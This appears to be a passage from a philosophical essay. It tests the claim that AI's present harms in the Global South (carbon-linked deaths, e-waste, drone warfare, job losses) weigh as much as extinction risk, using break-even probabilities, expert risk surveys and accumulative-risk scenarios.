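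Most of the deaths would be in places hotter and poorer than the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *A new study looks at “the mortality cost of carbon”*. About 83% of humanity lives in developing economies, so most of the victims would be there even if the deaths were spread evenly. This is some of the best evidence for Singh and Vale's view of who harms whom. The United States produced 70% of the AI emissions that Xie and colleagues found in 2024, and people elsewhere will suffer most of the harm. The victims will not know that AI contributed to their deaths, because nobody can trace a death in a heatwave to a particular power station.

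The harm will also grow. Xie and colleagues project emissions of 68.7 million tonnes in 2030 under current policies. If emissions rise linearly to that level, they will total about 312 million tonnes from 2024 to 2030, enough to cause between 33,000 and 70,000 deaths on Bressler's central estimates. Part of the growth comes from American companies that build their own gas turbines rather than wait years for a grid connection. By 2030 such on-site generation will supply about a fifth of the electricity for AI in the United States, and the sites that use it will emit more than the AI data centres of all other countries combined. A planning decision in Texas may therefore matter more to someone in Bangladesh or Niger than any data centre nearby.

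#### Could AI reduce emissions?

AI can also help to cut emissions. The IEA's examples include finding methane leaks from satellite images, improving the fuel mix in cement works, and controlling the heating and cooling of buildings. Existing applications, if people adopted them widely, could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what all data centres would emit that year in the IEA's central projection. By Bressler's figures, a cut of this size would prevent about 150,000 to 316,000 deaths, far more than AI's emissions now cause.

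But the IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure this happens. Many companies lack the data, skills or equipment, and some savings could lead people to use more energy elsewhere, for example by switching from the bus to a self-driving car. AI could also emit almost 3 billion tonnes of CO2 before its savings outweigh its own footprint, according to a study reported in Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026).

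Setting the savings from one kind of AI against the emissions of another is also misleading. A program that spots methane leaks may need far less computing than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and we could have the program without the chatbot. The savings are evidence that AI in general can be good for the climate, but we can't infer from them that every new data centre is.

The largest effect could come from economic growth. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate, including the emissions from computing, the emissions saved by AI applications, and the extra emissions from a larger economy. They compared a future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did with one in which it is like a new industrial revolution.

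| Future, if governments do little to cut emissions | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming that AI adds by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.8 | None |
| AI like earlier information technology | 76.2 | 0.1°C |
| AI like an industrial revolution | 111.1 | 0.8°C |

To offset its own effect on emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon the economy emits per dollar of output by about 28% in the milder case and 90% in the extreme one. Ye and colleagues think this would be very difficult.

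People would still be richer on average in both futures, because the climate damage would cancel only a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains. But the model leaves out how income is distributed. A farmer in the Sahel could suffer the extra 0.8°C without getting any of the gains.

The 2026 IEA report gives a less worrying picture of growth. It estimates that faster growth from AI would raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035 and that known uses of AI could save about 3%, so the two might roughly cancel out. That estimate stops in 2035, whereas most of the extra warming in Ye and colleagues' model comes later. The model's extreme result also depends on decades of weak climate policy. With the best carbon tax, climate costs would offset only 1% of the gains from an AI industrial revolution. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) notes that whether AI's long-run effect will be positive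 or negative is still in dispute.

### Electronic waste

When a company replaces its servers, the old ones become electronic waste. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) cites figures from the United Nations-backed *Global E-waste Monitor*, which reports that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 and will produce 82 million tonnes in 2030 if the trend continues. Official records show that recyclers collected only 22.3% of the 2022 total. Much of the rest ends up in landfill or with informal recyclers, who may burn cables for the copper or take circuit boards apart without protection. Lead, mercury and cadmium can then get into soil and water, and people living near the dumps often have no legal way to hold the companies responsible.

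AI's share of electronic waste was tiny until recently. Cosmos' *AI has a looming e-waste problem* describes a 2024 projection by Wang and colleagues for the servers behind generative AI. These servers produced about 2,600 tonnes of waste in 2023, or roughly one tonne in every 24,000 of the world's electronic waste. In the most aggressive scenario, they would produce 2.5 million tonnes in 2030, 3% of the projected world total.

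The same researchers expect generative AI to produce between 1.2 and 5.0 million tonnes of electronic waste in total from 2020 to 2030. If the world's electronic waste rises linearly from 62 million tonnes in 2022 to 82 million in 2030, it will total about 650 million tonnes over that period, and generative AI will account for 0.2% to 0.8% of it. The upper figure is a worst case that is "far from inevitable", according to Physics World's *Generative AI has an electronic waste problem, researchers warn*. Companies could avoid 62% of the waste from generative AI by using each server for one more year.

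(These figures also give a rough idea of AI's share of mining, since the metals in a discarded server came out of the ground a few years earlier. Generative AI probably takes at most a few per cent of the material that goes into electronics. Its share of a particular metal could be higher, because a server contains a different mix of metals from a fridge.)

The projection doesn't cover robots, or the phones and laptops that people throw away because they are too old to run AI software. If those count, AI's share of the waste could be larger.

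AI servers may also be less likely than other electronics to end up in an informal scrapyard, because a few large companies own most of them and can arrange bulk recycling. One European waste company reported reusing or recycling 81% of the mass of the servers it collected, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), though that figure probably reflects the recovery of bulk materials more than rarer metals. Some operators destroy old servers to protect the data on them. But high-income countries export electronic waste to poorer ones, and there seems to be no count of how many AI servers this includes.

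The best-known dump in the South is Agbogbloshie, in Ghana's capital, Accra. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) cites an estimate that it receives 15,000 tonnes of electronic waste. (The authorities demolished the main scrapyard in 2021, but much of the work moved nearby.) If AI servers had made up the same share of those 15,000 tonnes as they did of the world's electronic waste in 2023, they would have weighed about 630 kilograms, which could hardly have affected anyone's health. In the worst case for 2030, they would weigh about 450 tonnes, enough to add to the harm.

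### Damage to one place, and damage to the world

A mine or a dump can easily pass two of the five tests for an existential-level harm to the people who live beside it. The harm is severe, because lead poisoning can permanently damage a child's brain, and it can last, because land can stay poisoned for longer than anyone now alive will live. If a mine forces a small Indigenous people off the land that its way of life depends on, the harm could even be existential for that people.

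But the harm in these cases is hard to attribute to AI. E-International Relations mentions displaced Indigenous communities but does not name a people or say how much of the metal went to AI. The mines it describes produce cobalt, nickel and lithium, which are used much more for other purposes. At Agbogbloshie, the poisoning began long before generative AI existed. The planned data centres in Chile and Uruguay were much more clearly linked to AI than the old mines and dumps, but the expected harm did not happen. To support the claim that AI threatens a particular people, we would need evidence of a mine or data centre that exists largely because of AI and is destroying a place where that people lives.

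Everyone on Earth is exposed to the effects of carbon emissions, which will last for centuries, but AI's share of those emissions is small. In 2025, AI produced about 0.1–0.2% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, so the danger that rising seas pose to small island states would be almost the same without AI. Even the highest central estimate of deaths from a year of AI's emissions, 18,000, is about one in every 460,000 people alive today. At that rate, AI would have to run for more than 550 years to cause 10 million deaths, Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figure for a global catastrophe.

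The extra 0.8°C in Ye and colleagues' model is the only estimated effect here large enough to do damage on that scale. It would require AI to transform the world economy while governments did little about emissions until 2100, so it is a forecast of a future catastrophe rather than a measure of harm AI has already done.

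## Could present harms add up to a catastrophe for all of humanity?

The harm AI has done in the Global South so far is much too small to ruin humanity's future by itself. The contributory claim is that this harm could still make a later catastrophe more likely. To support that claim, we need a causal path from a harm in the South to human extinction or irreversible collapse.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

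*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligent system suddenly does something that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken societies over the years, until an event they might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

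Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. Misinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks reduce that capacity by 5 units a year, and repairs restore 3. After 25 years the capacity is down to 50, and a shock of 60 destroys the society. If repairs had restored 5 units a year, it would have survived. So we can't learn much from a list of harms unless we also know how fast people repair the damage.

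Kasirzadeh contrasts her view with that of Toby Ord, who wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Ord was using "catastrophe" to mean one decisive event, not a series of events that are bad in total. The disagreement is partly about words, since Kasirzadeh's version also has a triggering event, which we could call the decisive moment. But if a mild storm knocks down a house with rotten beams, an engineer will blame the rot. Kasirzadeh's point is that people who look only for a triggering event will overlook the accumulated harms that allow it to cause a catastrophe.

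The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is older than this debate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that Bostrom described one in 2002, although *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, treats them as a new class. Bostrom thought that evolution might slowly erode humanity's potential or core values, and that near-term choices could determine whether this happened. Kasirzadeh adds to this idea by starting from harms that AI researchers usually classify as social or ethical problems.

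(Not everyone uses "accumulative" in her sense. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the word covers harm that builds up through people's repeated use of AI, whether or not it could end in a collapse.)

### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh's main example is a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, by 2040, deepfakes have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments of all kinds watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and smaller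 countries must join one or face isolation.

The collapse then happens in stages:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which were already unstable, crash.
3. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions that nobody designed them for.
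5. Governments are too busy at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely hard and that the collapse could be irreversible. The scenario shows well how one failure can worsen the next, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Its trigger is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for healthy societies. To support the accumulative hypothesis, we would need to know how much better societies would have coped without the earlier damage.

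Kasirzadeh leaves this question open. She says researchers still need to identify the critical thresholds and test the accumulative hypothesis with computer simulations. She also says there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis. That may be right, but it doesn't establish how likely either hypothesis is.

### How existing AI could worsen known dangers

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest version of the contributory claim. They borrow Ord's idea of a "risk factor", which gives his account room for gradual causes too. A risk factor is a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves us less able to respond to one, even though it may not be an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to build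 or use weapons they would otherwise have avoided.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI which already exists, or which companies are close to deploying, could be a risk factor for several dangers:

| Danger | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | An AI arms race raises tension between nuclear powers, and better cyberattacks may tempt one to strike first |
| Pandemics | False information makes people less willing to follow health advice, and AI may help someone to design a pathogen |
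| Climate change | Social media algorithms promote misleading claims, and AI uses energy and helps companies to find oil |
| Unaligned AI | Countries or companies in a race skip safety work |
| Permanent repression | Governments use AI to watch everyone, and their rule becomes very hard to end |

They don't think that AI has much effect on the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes, except by weakening our ability to cooperate.

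Some of the first steps on these paths are well documented. For example, conspiracy theories about vaccines spread on social media during the Covid-19 pandemic, and governments of every type have bought AI surveillance systems. The later steps rest mostly on arguments about what could happen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate any probabilities, and they deliberately say little about AI's benefits. If AI helps one person design a pathogen and a thousand others design vaccines, the overall risk might fall.

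Another problem with using these paths to defend Singh and Vale is that most of them start with rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, or with polarised voters in rich democracies. They support the claim that *AI* contributes to existential risk, but Singh and Vale need the *harm to people in the South* to contribute to it. The first claim can be true and the second false if the harm and the existential risk have the same cause. For example, an arms race between great powers could lead to both cheap autonomous drones in Sudan and a nuclear crisis over Taiwan. The deaths in Sudan would not have contributed to the crisis, so preventing them would not prevent it.

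### From a regional war to a nuclear war

One path that does start in the South runs through armed conflict:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Outside powers arm the sides in a regional war | Evidence from several wars |
| 2. AI makes such wars deadlier or more common | Partial evidence for drones, little for AI |
| 3. A war sets nuclear powers against each other | Precedents, but none that AI caused |
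| 4. They use many nuclear weapons | Conjecture |
| 5. Smoke from burning cities cools the planet and causes famine | Scientific support, but the scale is disputed |
| 6. Humanity never recovers | Conjecture |

For the first link, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) mentions accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and other weapons to the sides in Sudan's war. China has reportedly sold drones to the Congolese government, while Rwanda has sent troops to help the M23 rebels.

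They also give reasons to believe the second link. A government that fights with autonomous weapons loses fewer soldiers, so its voters may object less to a war. Small groups could carry out attacks that once required an army, and automated systems that make a mistake could exchange several rounds of fire before anyone intervened. These predictions are sensible, but the records from Sudan and Libya don't show that AI has had any of these effects yet.

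The third link has happened without AI. In 1962 the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the superpowers came close to war. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles and drones. They stopped well short of a nuclear exchange, which is some evidence that the fourth link is weak, but it is only one case.

Some invented numbers show how uncertain the whole chain is. Suppose that AI leads to one extra regional war each decade. The war has a 5% chance of setting nuclear powers against each other, who then have a 10% chance of fighting a large nuclear war, which has a 5% chance of ending civilisation for good:

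0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000

A 1-in-4,000 chance per decade of losing humanity's whole future would be well worth reducing. But if each of the three guesses behind that figure is ten times too high, the real chance is 1 in 4 million, and we have no evidence that would let us distinguish between the two.

### Inequality that nobody can undo

On the other path, AI makes the gap between rich and poor so wide, and the rich so secure, that most people stay poor and powerless for the rest of history, even without a collapse.

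| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. AI reduces the demand for cheap labour | Partial evidence: hiring has slowed, but outsourcing still employs more people each year |
| 2. Most of the gains go to whoever owns the AI | AI development is concentrated, but the size of the gains is a projection |
| 3. Poor countries and workers lose their bargaining power | Argument from economics |
| 4. Rulers use AI to prevent revolt | Evidence of surveillance, but not of permanent regimes |
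| 5. Nothing ever reverses this | Conjecture |

Abungu and colleagues argue for the first two links. They expect AI to erode the South's advantage in cheap labour, and think the countries that build the best AI would probably capture most of the gains. Poorer countries already depend on richer ones economically and politically, and would then depend on them even more.

The third and fourth links matter most for permanence. In the past, rulers and employers had to share some of their wealth because they needed workers, who could strike, and soldiers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the work and the policing, people would lose that leverage. Abungu and colleagues point out that an AI system its owner can control may be less likely than a human soldier to disobey out of conscience or to overthrow the ruler. They cite reports that governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe, among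 others, already use AI to monitor journalists and activists.

Suppose that machines do all the work, so that people live only on what their machines earn. In a rich country, each person owns machines worth $1 million, and in a poor country, $50,000. The machines earn 10% a year, and everyone reinvests half:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person now | $100,000 | $5,000 |
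| Income per person after 50 years | $1.15 million | $57,000 |

The rich country starts out 20 times richer than the poor one and stays 20 times richer. Today a poor country can catch up by putting its people to work, but in this scenario their work is worth nothing. If people in the poor country have to spend all of their $5,000 on food and rent, they can't reinvest any of it, and after 50 years the rich country is about 230 times richer.

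But in the version where everyone reinvests, people in the poor country end up with $57,000 a year, so inequality can be permanent without making poor people miserable. A flawed realisation must be dismal as well as irremediable, so this path also requires something that keeps poor people deprived. For example, they might be unable to save, or their rulers might take the income.

Machines this capable would replace workers in the North too, so the lasting division would probably be between the people who own machines and everyone else, wherever they live. That outcome is closer to an existential catastrophe because it would affect most of humanity, but it is less specifically a harm to the Global South.

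Present harm in the South could still contribute by leaving countries poorer when labour loses its value, if future incomes then depend on who owns the machines. A country that AI had deprived of ten years of growth would have less to invest, weaker courts and fewer allies. This seems to me the most plausible way for a present economic harm to have permanent effects, though it is a guess about a technology that nobody has built.

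### Would societies recover?

One objection is that societies adapt, as people did when they eventually rebuilt after the Black Death and the fall of the Western Roman Empire. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any past civilisation. Covid-19 began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere within months, so a collapse today might affect every part of the world.

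Covid-19 shows how fast a shock can spread, but it did not prevent recovery. The world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic, partly because global connections also let scientists and factories in several countries share the work of making vaccines. Kasirzadeh's reply works better for a disaster that hits every country at once, because no unaffected country would be left to send help.

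*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a civilisation can recover without regaining today's institutions or technologies. If the survivors of Kasirzadeh's blackout lost the internet and half their cities, but their great-grandchildren could build new ones, the disaster would not be existential. Some survivors might well be farmers in the South who had never relied on a power grid, though they would still lose imported fertiliser and medicine.

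History is weaker evidence than it seems that humanity would recover from a collapse. If an earlier disaster had wiped out humanity, nobody would be alive to record it, so we were bound to find a record of survival. Past societies also had no nuclear weapons or engineered diseases to use as they collapsed. Still, the many recoveries from regional collapses are evidence that societies can rebuild, and anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain what would prevent that.

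The objection has less force against permanent inequality, which doesn't involve a collapse. Empires and aristocracies have always eventually fallen to rebels, rival states or their own armies. If AI removed all of these threats, we could infer little about the future from past falls. The whole chain depends on the conjecture that AI could do this.

### Southern reasons to fear more capable AI

Singh and Vale treat superintelligence as a preoccupation of the North. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group with roots in Nairobi, thinks that the South has reasons of its own to worry about it. In their 2024 paper, he and his co-authors define "highly capable AI" as systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks, and expect them within five to ten years. Besides poverty, war and repression, they fear three things:

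- **Manipulation.** Surveys find that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do, so a persuasive system might find it easier to mislead them.
- **Cultural subordination.** Companies train their models mostly on Western text and then adjust them to suit Western preferences. If everyone uses these models, other cultures may lose ground.
- **Mass death.** A system with goals that conflict with human welfare could kill a great many people, or everyone.

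The paper consists mostly of forecasts, and some of them are shaky. For instance, high trust in AI may partly reflect good experiences with it. But the last item on the list undermines the choice Singh and Vale offer between present harm and far-off apocalypse. If a superintelligence killed everyone, about five in six victims would live in the South, and most of them would have had no say in building it. Abungu and colleagues call mass deaths there particularly unjust when the technology mainly benefits the North, which is very close to Singh and Vale's complaint.

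In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that Southern countries could affect how dangerous AI becomes in four ways. Companies might train powerful models on computers in India or another Southern country, whose government could then regulate them. Southern developers could modify openly released models, and governments could require them to assess the risks first. Southern workers help train models by rating their answers. Southern governments also help write international rules.

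The proposal about workers is especially relevant to Singh and Vale. If governments raised the minimum wage for this work and required psychological support, they would help the workers now and make it more expensive to build dangerous systems. Abungu and colleagues admit that the largest companies could pay the extra cost. Companies can also use AI instead of people to rate answers, so this source of influence may not last.

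International rules look more promising. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India led developing countries in insisting that rich countries cut emissions first, and the final agreement reflected this. Southern countries might similarly insist on safety rules for AI. But they could also use their influence to resist such rules if they decided they needed powerful AI for economic development, as India once argued it needed coal.

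### What Singh and Vale would give up

The contributory claim is useful for persuading people who care mainly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative hypothesis will bring them together with people who work on AI's social harms. But if a present harm matters *only* because it might lead to a global catastrophe, then its victims matter only because what happens to them could endanger everyone else.

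Suppose a mediator has time to end only one of two wars. The first will kill 50,000 people and has no chance of spreading. The second will kill 500 and has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the end of civilisation. Someone who cares about present harms only because they might lead to a global catastrophe would end the second war and see no reason to end the first.

The same person might accept a remedy that didn't help the victims. A hotline between nuclear powers could stop a regional war from escalating while drones kept hitting markets. A repressive government might reduce the risk of a wider collapse by crushing protests. And if researchers proved that regional wars never lead to nuclear ones, the deaths in those wars would no longer count toward existential risk, though nothing would have changed for the people dying.

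Singh and Vale object to judging AI only by whether it threatens humanity as a whole. Anyone who defends people in the South purely because harming them raises that risk accepts the same standard. Singh and Vale could consistently say that the harm is terrible in itself and also raises the risk of something worse, but their argument would have to rest mainly on the first claim. A funder moved only by the second would probably pay for research on military AI in South Asia long before helping anyone at a scrapyard in Accra.

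## Do these harms weigh as much as a risk of extinction?

Singh and Vale say that the risks the South faces now match the feared catastrophes in both magnitude and moral significance. The most charitable reading is that they are comparing these harms with the risk of extinction, rather than with extinction itself. A harm could be far smaller than extinction and still be as bad as a 1% chance of it. We can compare magnitudes with arithmetic if we have a rough idea of how likely extinction is. Moral significance is harder to compare, because a death might matter more depending on who dies, how many people share the risk, or who caused it.

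### The break-even probability

The break-even probability of a harm is the chance of extinction whose expected deaths equal the deaths from that harm. If we count only people who are alive today, then:

break-even probability = deaths from the harm ÷ 8.3 billion

A harm that kills 100,000 people has the same expected deaths as a 0.0012% chance of extinction, or about 1 in 83,000. A 1% chance of extinction has the same expected deaths as a disaster certain to kill 83 million people, about the same as the higher estimates of deaths in the Second World War.

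The table applies the formula to the death figures for military and environmental harm.

| Harm | Deaths | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on the Minab school | At least 168 | 0.000002% |
| AI's carbon emissions in 2025 | 3,500 to 18,000 by 2100 | 0.00004% to 0.0002% |
| AI's carbon emissions from 2024 to 2030 | 33,000 to 70,000 by 2100 | 0.0004% to 0.0008% |
| Every death in Gaza since October 2023 | 74,772 | 0.0009% |
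| Every death in Gaza and in the first three years of Sudan's war | About 134,000 | 0.0016% |

The largest military figure and the largest climate figure add up to 204,000 deaths, which gives a break-even probability of 0.0025%, or 1 in 41,000. This total is almost certainly much higher than the number of deaths AI has caused, because it includes everyone who died in two wars. But it leaves out people who were injured, traumatised or made poorer.

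Nobody has established a death toll for lost jobs, so we have to convert lost welfare into deaths. Suppose AI prevented Philippine outsourcing from adding the 60,000 jobs it would have added in 2025 at the previous year's growth rate. If each job would have supported five people, and each person loses a quarter of their welfare for two years, the total loss is 150,000 years of welfare. If each death loses 40 years of welfare, that is as bad as 3,750 deaths, which would add less than 2% to the total.

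Using the forecast instead of the record gives a much higher result. If all 130 million at-risk jobs in poorer countries disappeared, and 520 million people suffered the same loss, the harm would be as bad as 6.5 million deaths. The break-even probability would then be 0.08%, about 30 times the figure for all the deaths in the table. Of the three kinds of harm, economic harm has the most room to grow in the near future, but the forecast losses haven't happened yet.

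### How likely is extinction?

The estimates of extinction risk from AI that people were still citing in 2025 and 2026 vary widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists gave a median estimate of roughly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. The generalists, chosen for their good forecasting records, gave about 0.4%. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5%, though the question also covered permanent disempowerment as severe as extinction.

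| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive today | Compared with 204,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 33 million | 160 times as many |
| 3% | 249 million | 1,200 times as many |
| 5% | 415 million | 2,000 times as many |

At the high end, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. You can reject the claim of equal magnitude without agreeing with them, because even a 0.4% chance of extinction is far above the break-even probability of about 1 in 41,000. The claim is true only for someone who puts the chance below that. A sceptic could reasonably do so, but would have to be very confident.

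This comparison is slightly unfair, because the forecasts cover most of a century and the wars have lasted about three years each. Saeri and colleagues also report forecasts up to 2030, which gave a 0.01% to 0.35% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than about 800 million people. That implies at least 80,000 expected deaths at the bottom of the range and at least 2.8 million at the top. The bottom figure is lower than 204,000, so the equivalence claim might be true over a few years.

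But a short period leaves out most of what people fear, which is systems that don't exist yet. The lowest forecast also came from people who answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

### People who do not exist yet

So far, these figures ignore everyone who might be born later. If we add the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, the break-even probability for 100,000 deaths is:

100,000 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion

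Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth at least 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, preventing a 1-in-5-million chance of extinction would be better than saving a billion people from certain death, and no present harm could weigh as much as any non-negligible extinction risk. Many people would take these results as a sign that the calculation is flawed.

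In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. One of his reasons is background risk, the chance that humanity dies out from other causes. Bostrom's estimate assumes a billion lives per century. If the chance of extinction is 10% every century, humanity will last another ten centuries on average, so we should expect only about 10 billion future lives.

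Adding the 8.3 billion people alive now brings the total to 18.3 billion lives, so the break-even probability for 100,000 deaths is 0.00055%. This is about half the figure for living people alone, and about 550,000 times higher than the figure with Bostrom's numbers. The usual reply is that the danger will pass, and that if humanity survives the next century or two and then becomes very safe, most of the enormous future remains. The case for ignoring present harms therefore requires extinction to be both fairly likely soon and very unlikely for a long time afterwards.

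Person-affecting views exclude the extra lives for a different reason. They hold that an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody. Your death tomorrow would be bad for you, but if your great-granddaughter is never conceived, there is nobody for whom that is bad. Extinction would then be about as bad as 8.3 billion deaths, plus whatever people lose when their children and life's work have no future, and the break-even probability would go back up to 0.0012%. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's view that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering of people who exist has much the same effect.

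A well-known problem for these views is that it seems wrong to create a child who will live in agony, even though not creating the child would be bad for nobody. Most people who hold such views therefore treat misery and happiness differently, and it is hard to explain why.

Person-affecting views also cause a problem for Singh and Vale. Some of the people whom AI's emissions will kill by 2100 have not been born. A cleaner energy policy would change who meets whom, and so which children are born, so some of these victims would never have existed under it. On a strict person-affecting view, the emissions did not make these people worse off, so they have no complaint. A looser view can count harm to whoever will exist while giving no weight to lives that never begin. Singh and Vale would need the looser view, because the strict one would reduce the weight of the environmental harm as well as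 that of extinction.

The claim of equal magnitude fails even if we leave out future people. That excludes Bostrom's astronomical numbers, but a 1% chance of extinction still means 83 million expected deaths.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

The *Prioritization* paper compares AI's present and future risks. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

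For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as usual and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the probability the experts gave to catastrophic harm with those precautions.

| Risk from AI | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with precautions |
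|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with ours) | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 7% |

The first five risks were the only ones above 10%, and they include all three of Singh and Vale's kinds of harm, since "weapons" covers autonomous weapons. The experts thought environmental harm was as likely to be catastrophic as dangerous capabilities, and more likely than misalignment, which most writers on superintelligence worry about. This seems to strongly support the equivalence claim.

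However, "catastrophic" is a very broad category that includes extinction. A harm could qualify by killing more than a million people, costing more than $100 billion, or doing comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. One of the experts pointed out that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even in a future where things were going well overall.

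Suppose that two risks each have a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the first catastrophe happens, it always kills a million people. If the second happens, it has a 1-in-100 chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. The first risk has 120,000 expected deaths and the second has about 10 million, but the experts could give both the same rating.

The parity also depends on the precautions. Without them, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and about 17% for misalignment, and neither environmental harm nor inequality was among the five risks with the highest average severity. Neither made the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. They seem to have thought cheap precautions would do more about dangerous AI systems than about inequality, which one of them called "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems".

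It is also unclear whether the experts separated AI's part in a harm from the whole harm. Vasco Grilo, in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk. If not, the experts may just have associated AI with existing dangers. The question is especially relevant to the environment. AI produces about 0.1–0.2% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, so it is hard to see how its environmental harm could have a 12% chance of causing a million deaths by 2030. One expert wrote that the environmental risk was already severe without AI, but that AI added a significant portion. Some of the others may have been thinking about financial losses.

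Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 people rated environmental harm and 66 rated inequality. People who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do. The sample is also the kind Singh and Vale complained about. Of the 211 experts whose region Saeri and colleagues list, 79% came from Europe or North America, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa.

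The researchers draw only a modest conclusion from these numbers. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the team, as saying that experts think these things are "worth paying attention to now". The study supports that conclusion for inequality and environmental harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under most risk frameworks. But two risks can both be intolerable even if one is a hundred times worse.

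### Is extinction too speculative to count?

Critics of the focus on extinction often say that AI's present harms are already happening, while extinction is only a guess. El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, makes this distinction in *Humanity in the Age of AI* by dividing AI risks into observable and speculative levels. The observable risks include job losses, bias and the concentration of power. The speculative ones are recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly designs a better version of itself, and a misaligned superintelligence.

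His argument goes roughly like this:

1. For AI to cause extinction, machines would have to improve themselves until they were far more intelligent than us, and then turn out to be lethally misaligned.
2. The statistician I. J. Good described this kind of intelligence explosion in 1965, and nobody has observed one in the sixty years since.
3. So we should become more sceptical that it will happen soon.
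4. Meanwhile, the observable harms are large and neglected, and talk of extinction distracts from them.

To support the second step, El Louadi says that AI has improved smoothly as companies have spent more on computing, with no sudden acceleration. He also says progress is getting more expensive. Annual spending on research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the best systems were already close to that, so the gains had to shrink however fast AI was improving.

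His third step is sound as far as it goes. If you expected to see something by now and you haven't, you should be less confident that it is coming. The question is how much less. Suppose you start with a 3% chance of extinction, and think that if the danger were real, there would have been a 50% chance of seeing a clear sign of it by 2025. If you saw no sign, your estimate should fall to:

(0.03 × 0.5) ÷ (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97) = 1.5%

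This is still about 600 times the break-even probability for 204,000 deaths. To get from 3% to 0.0025%, you would have to be about 99.9% sure that a real danger would have been evident by 2025. Few people who worry about superintelligence expected that, since they think the danger will come from machines much more capable than those of 2025.

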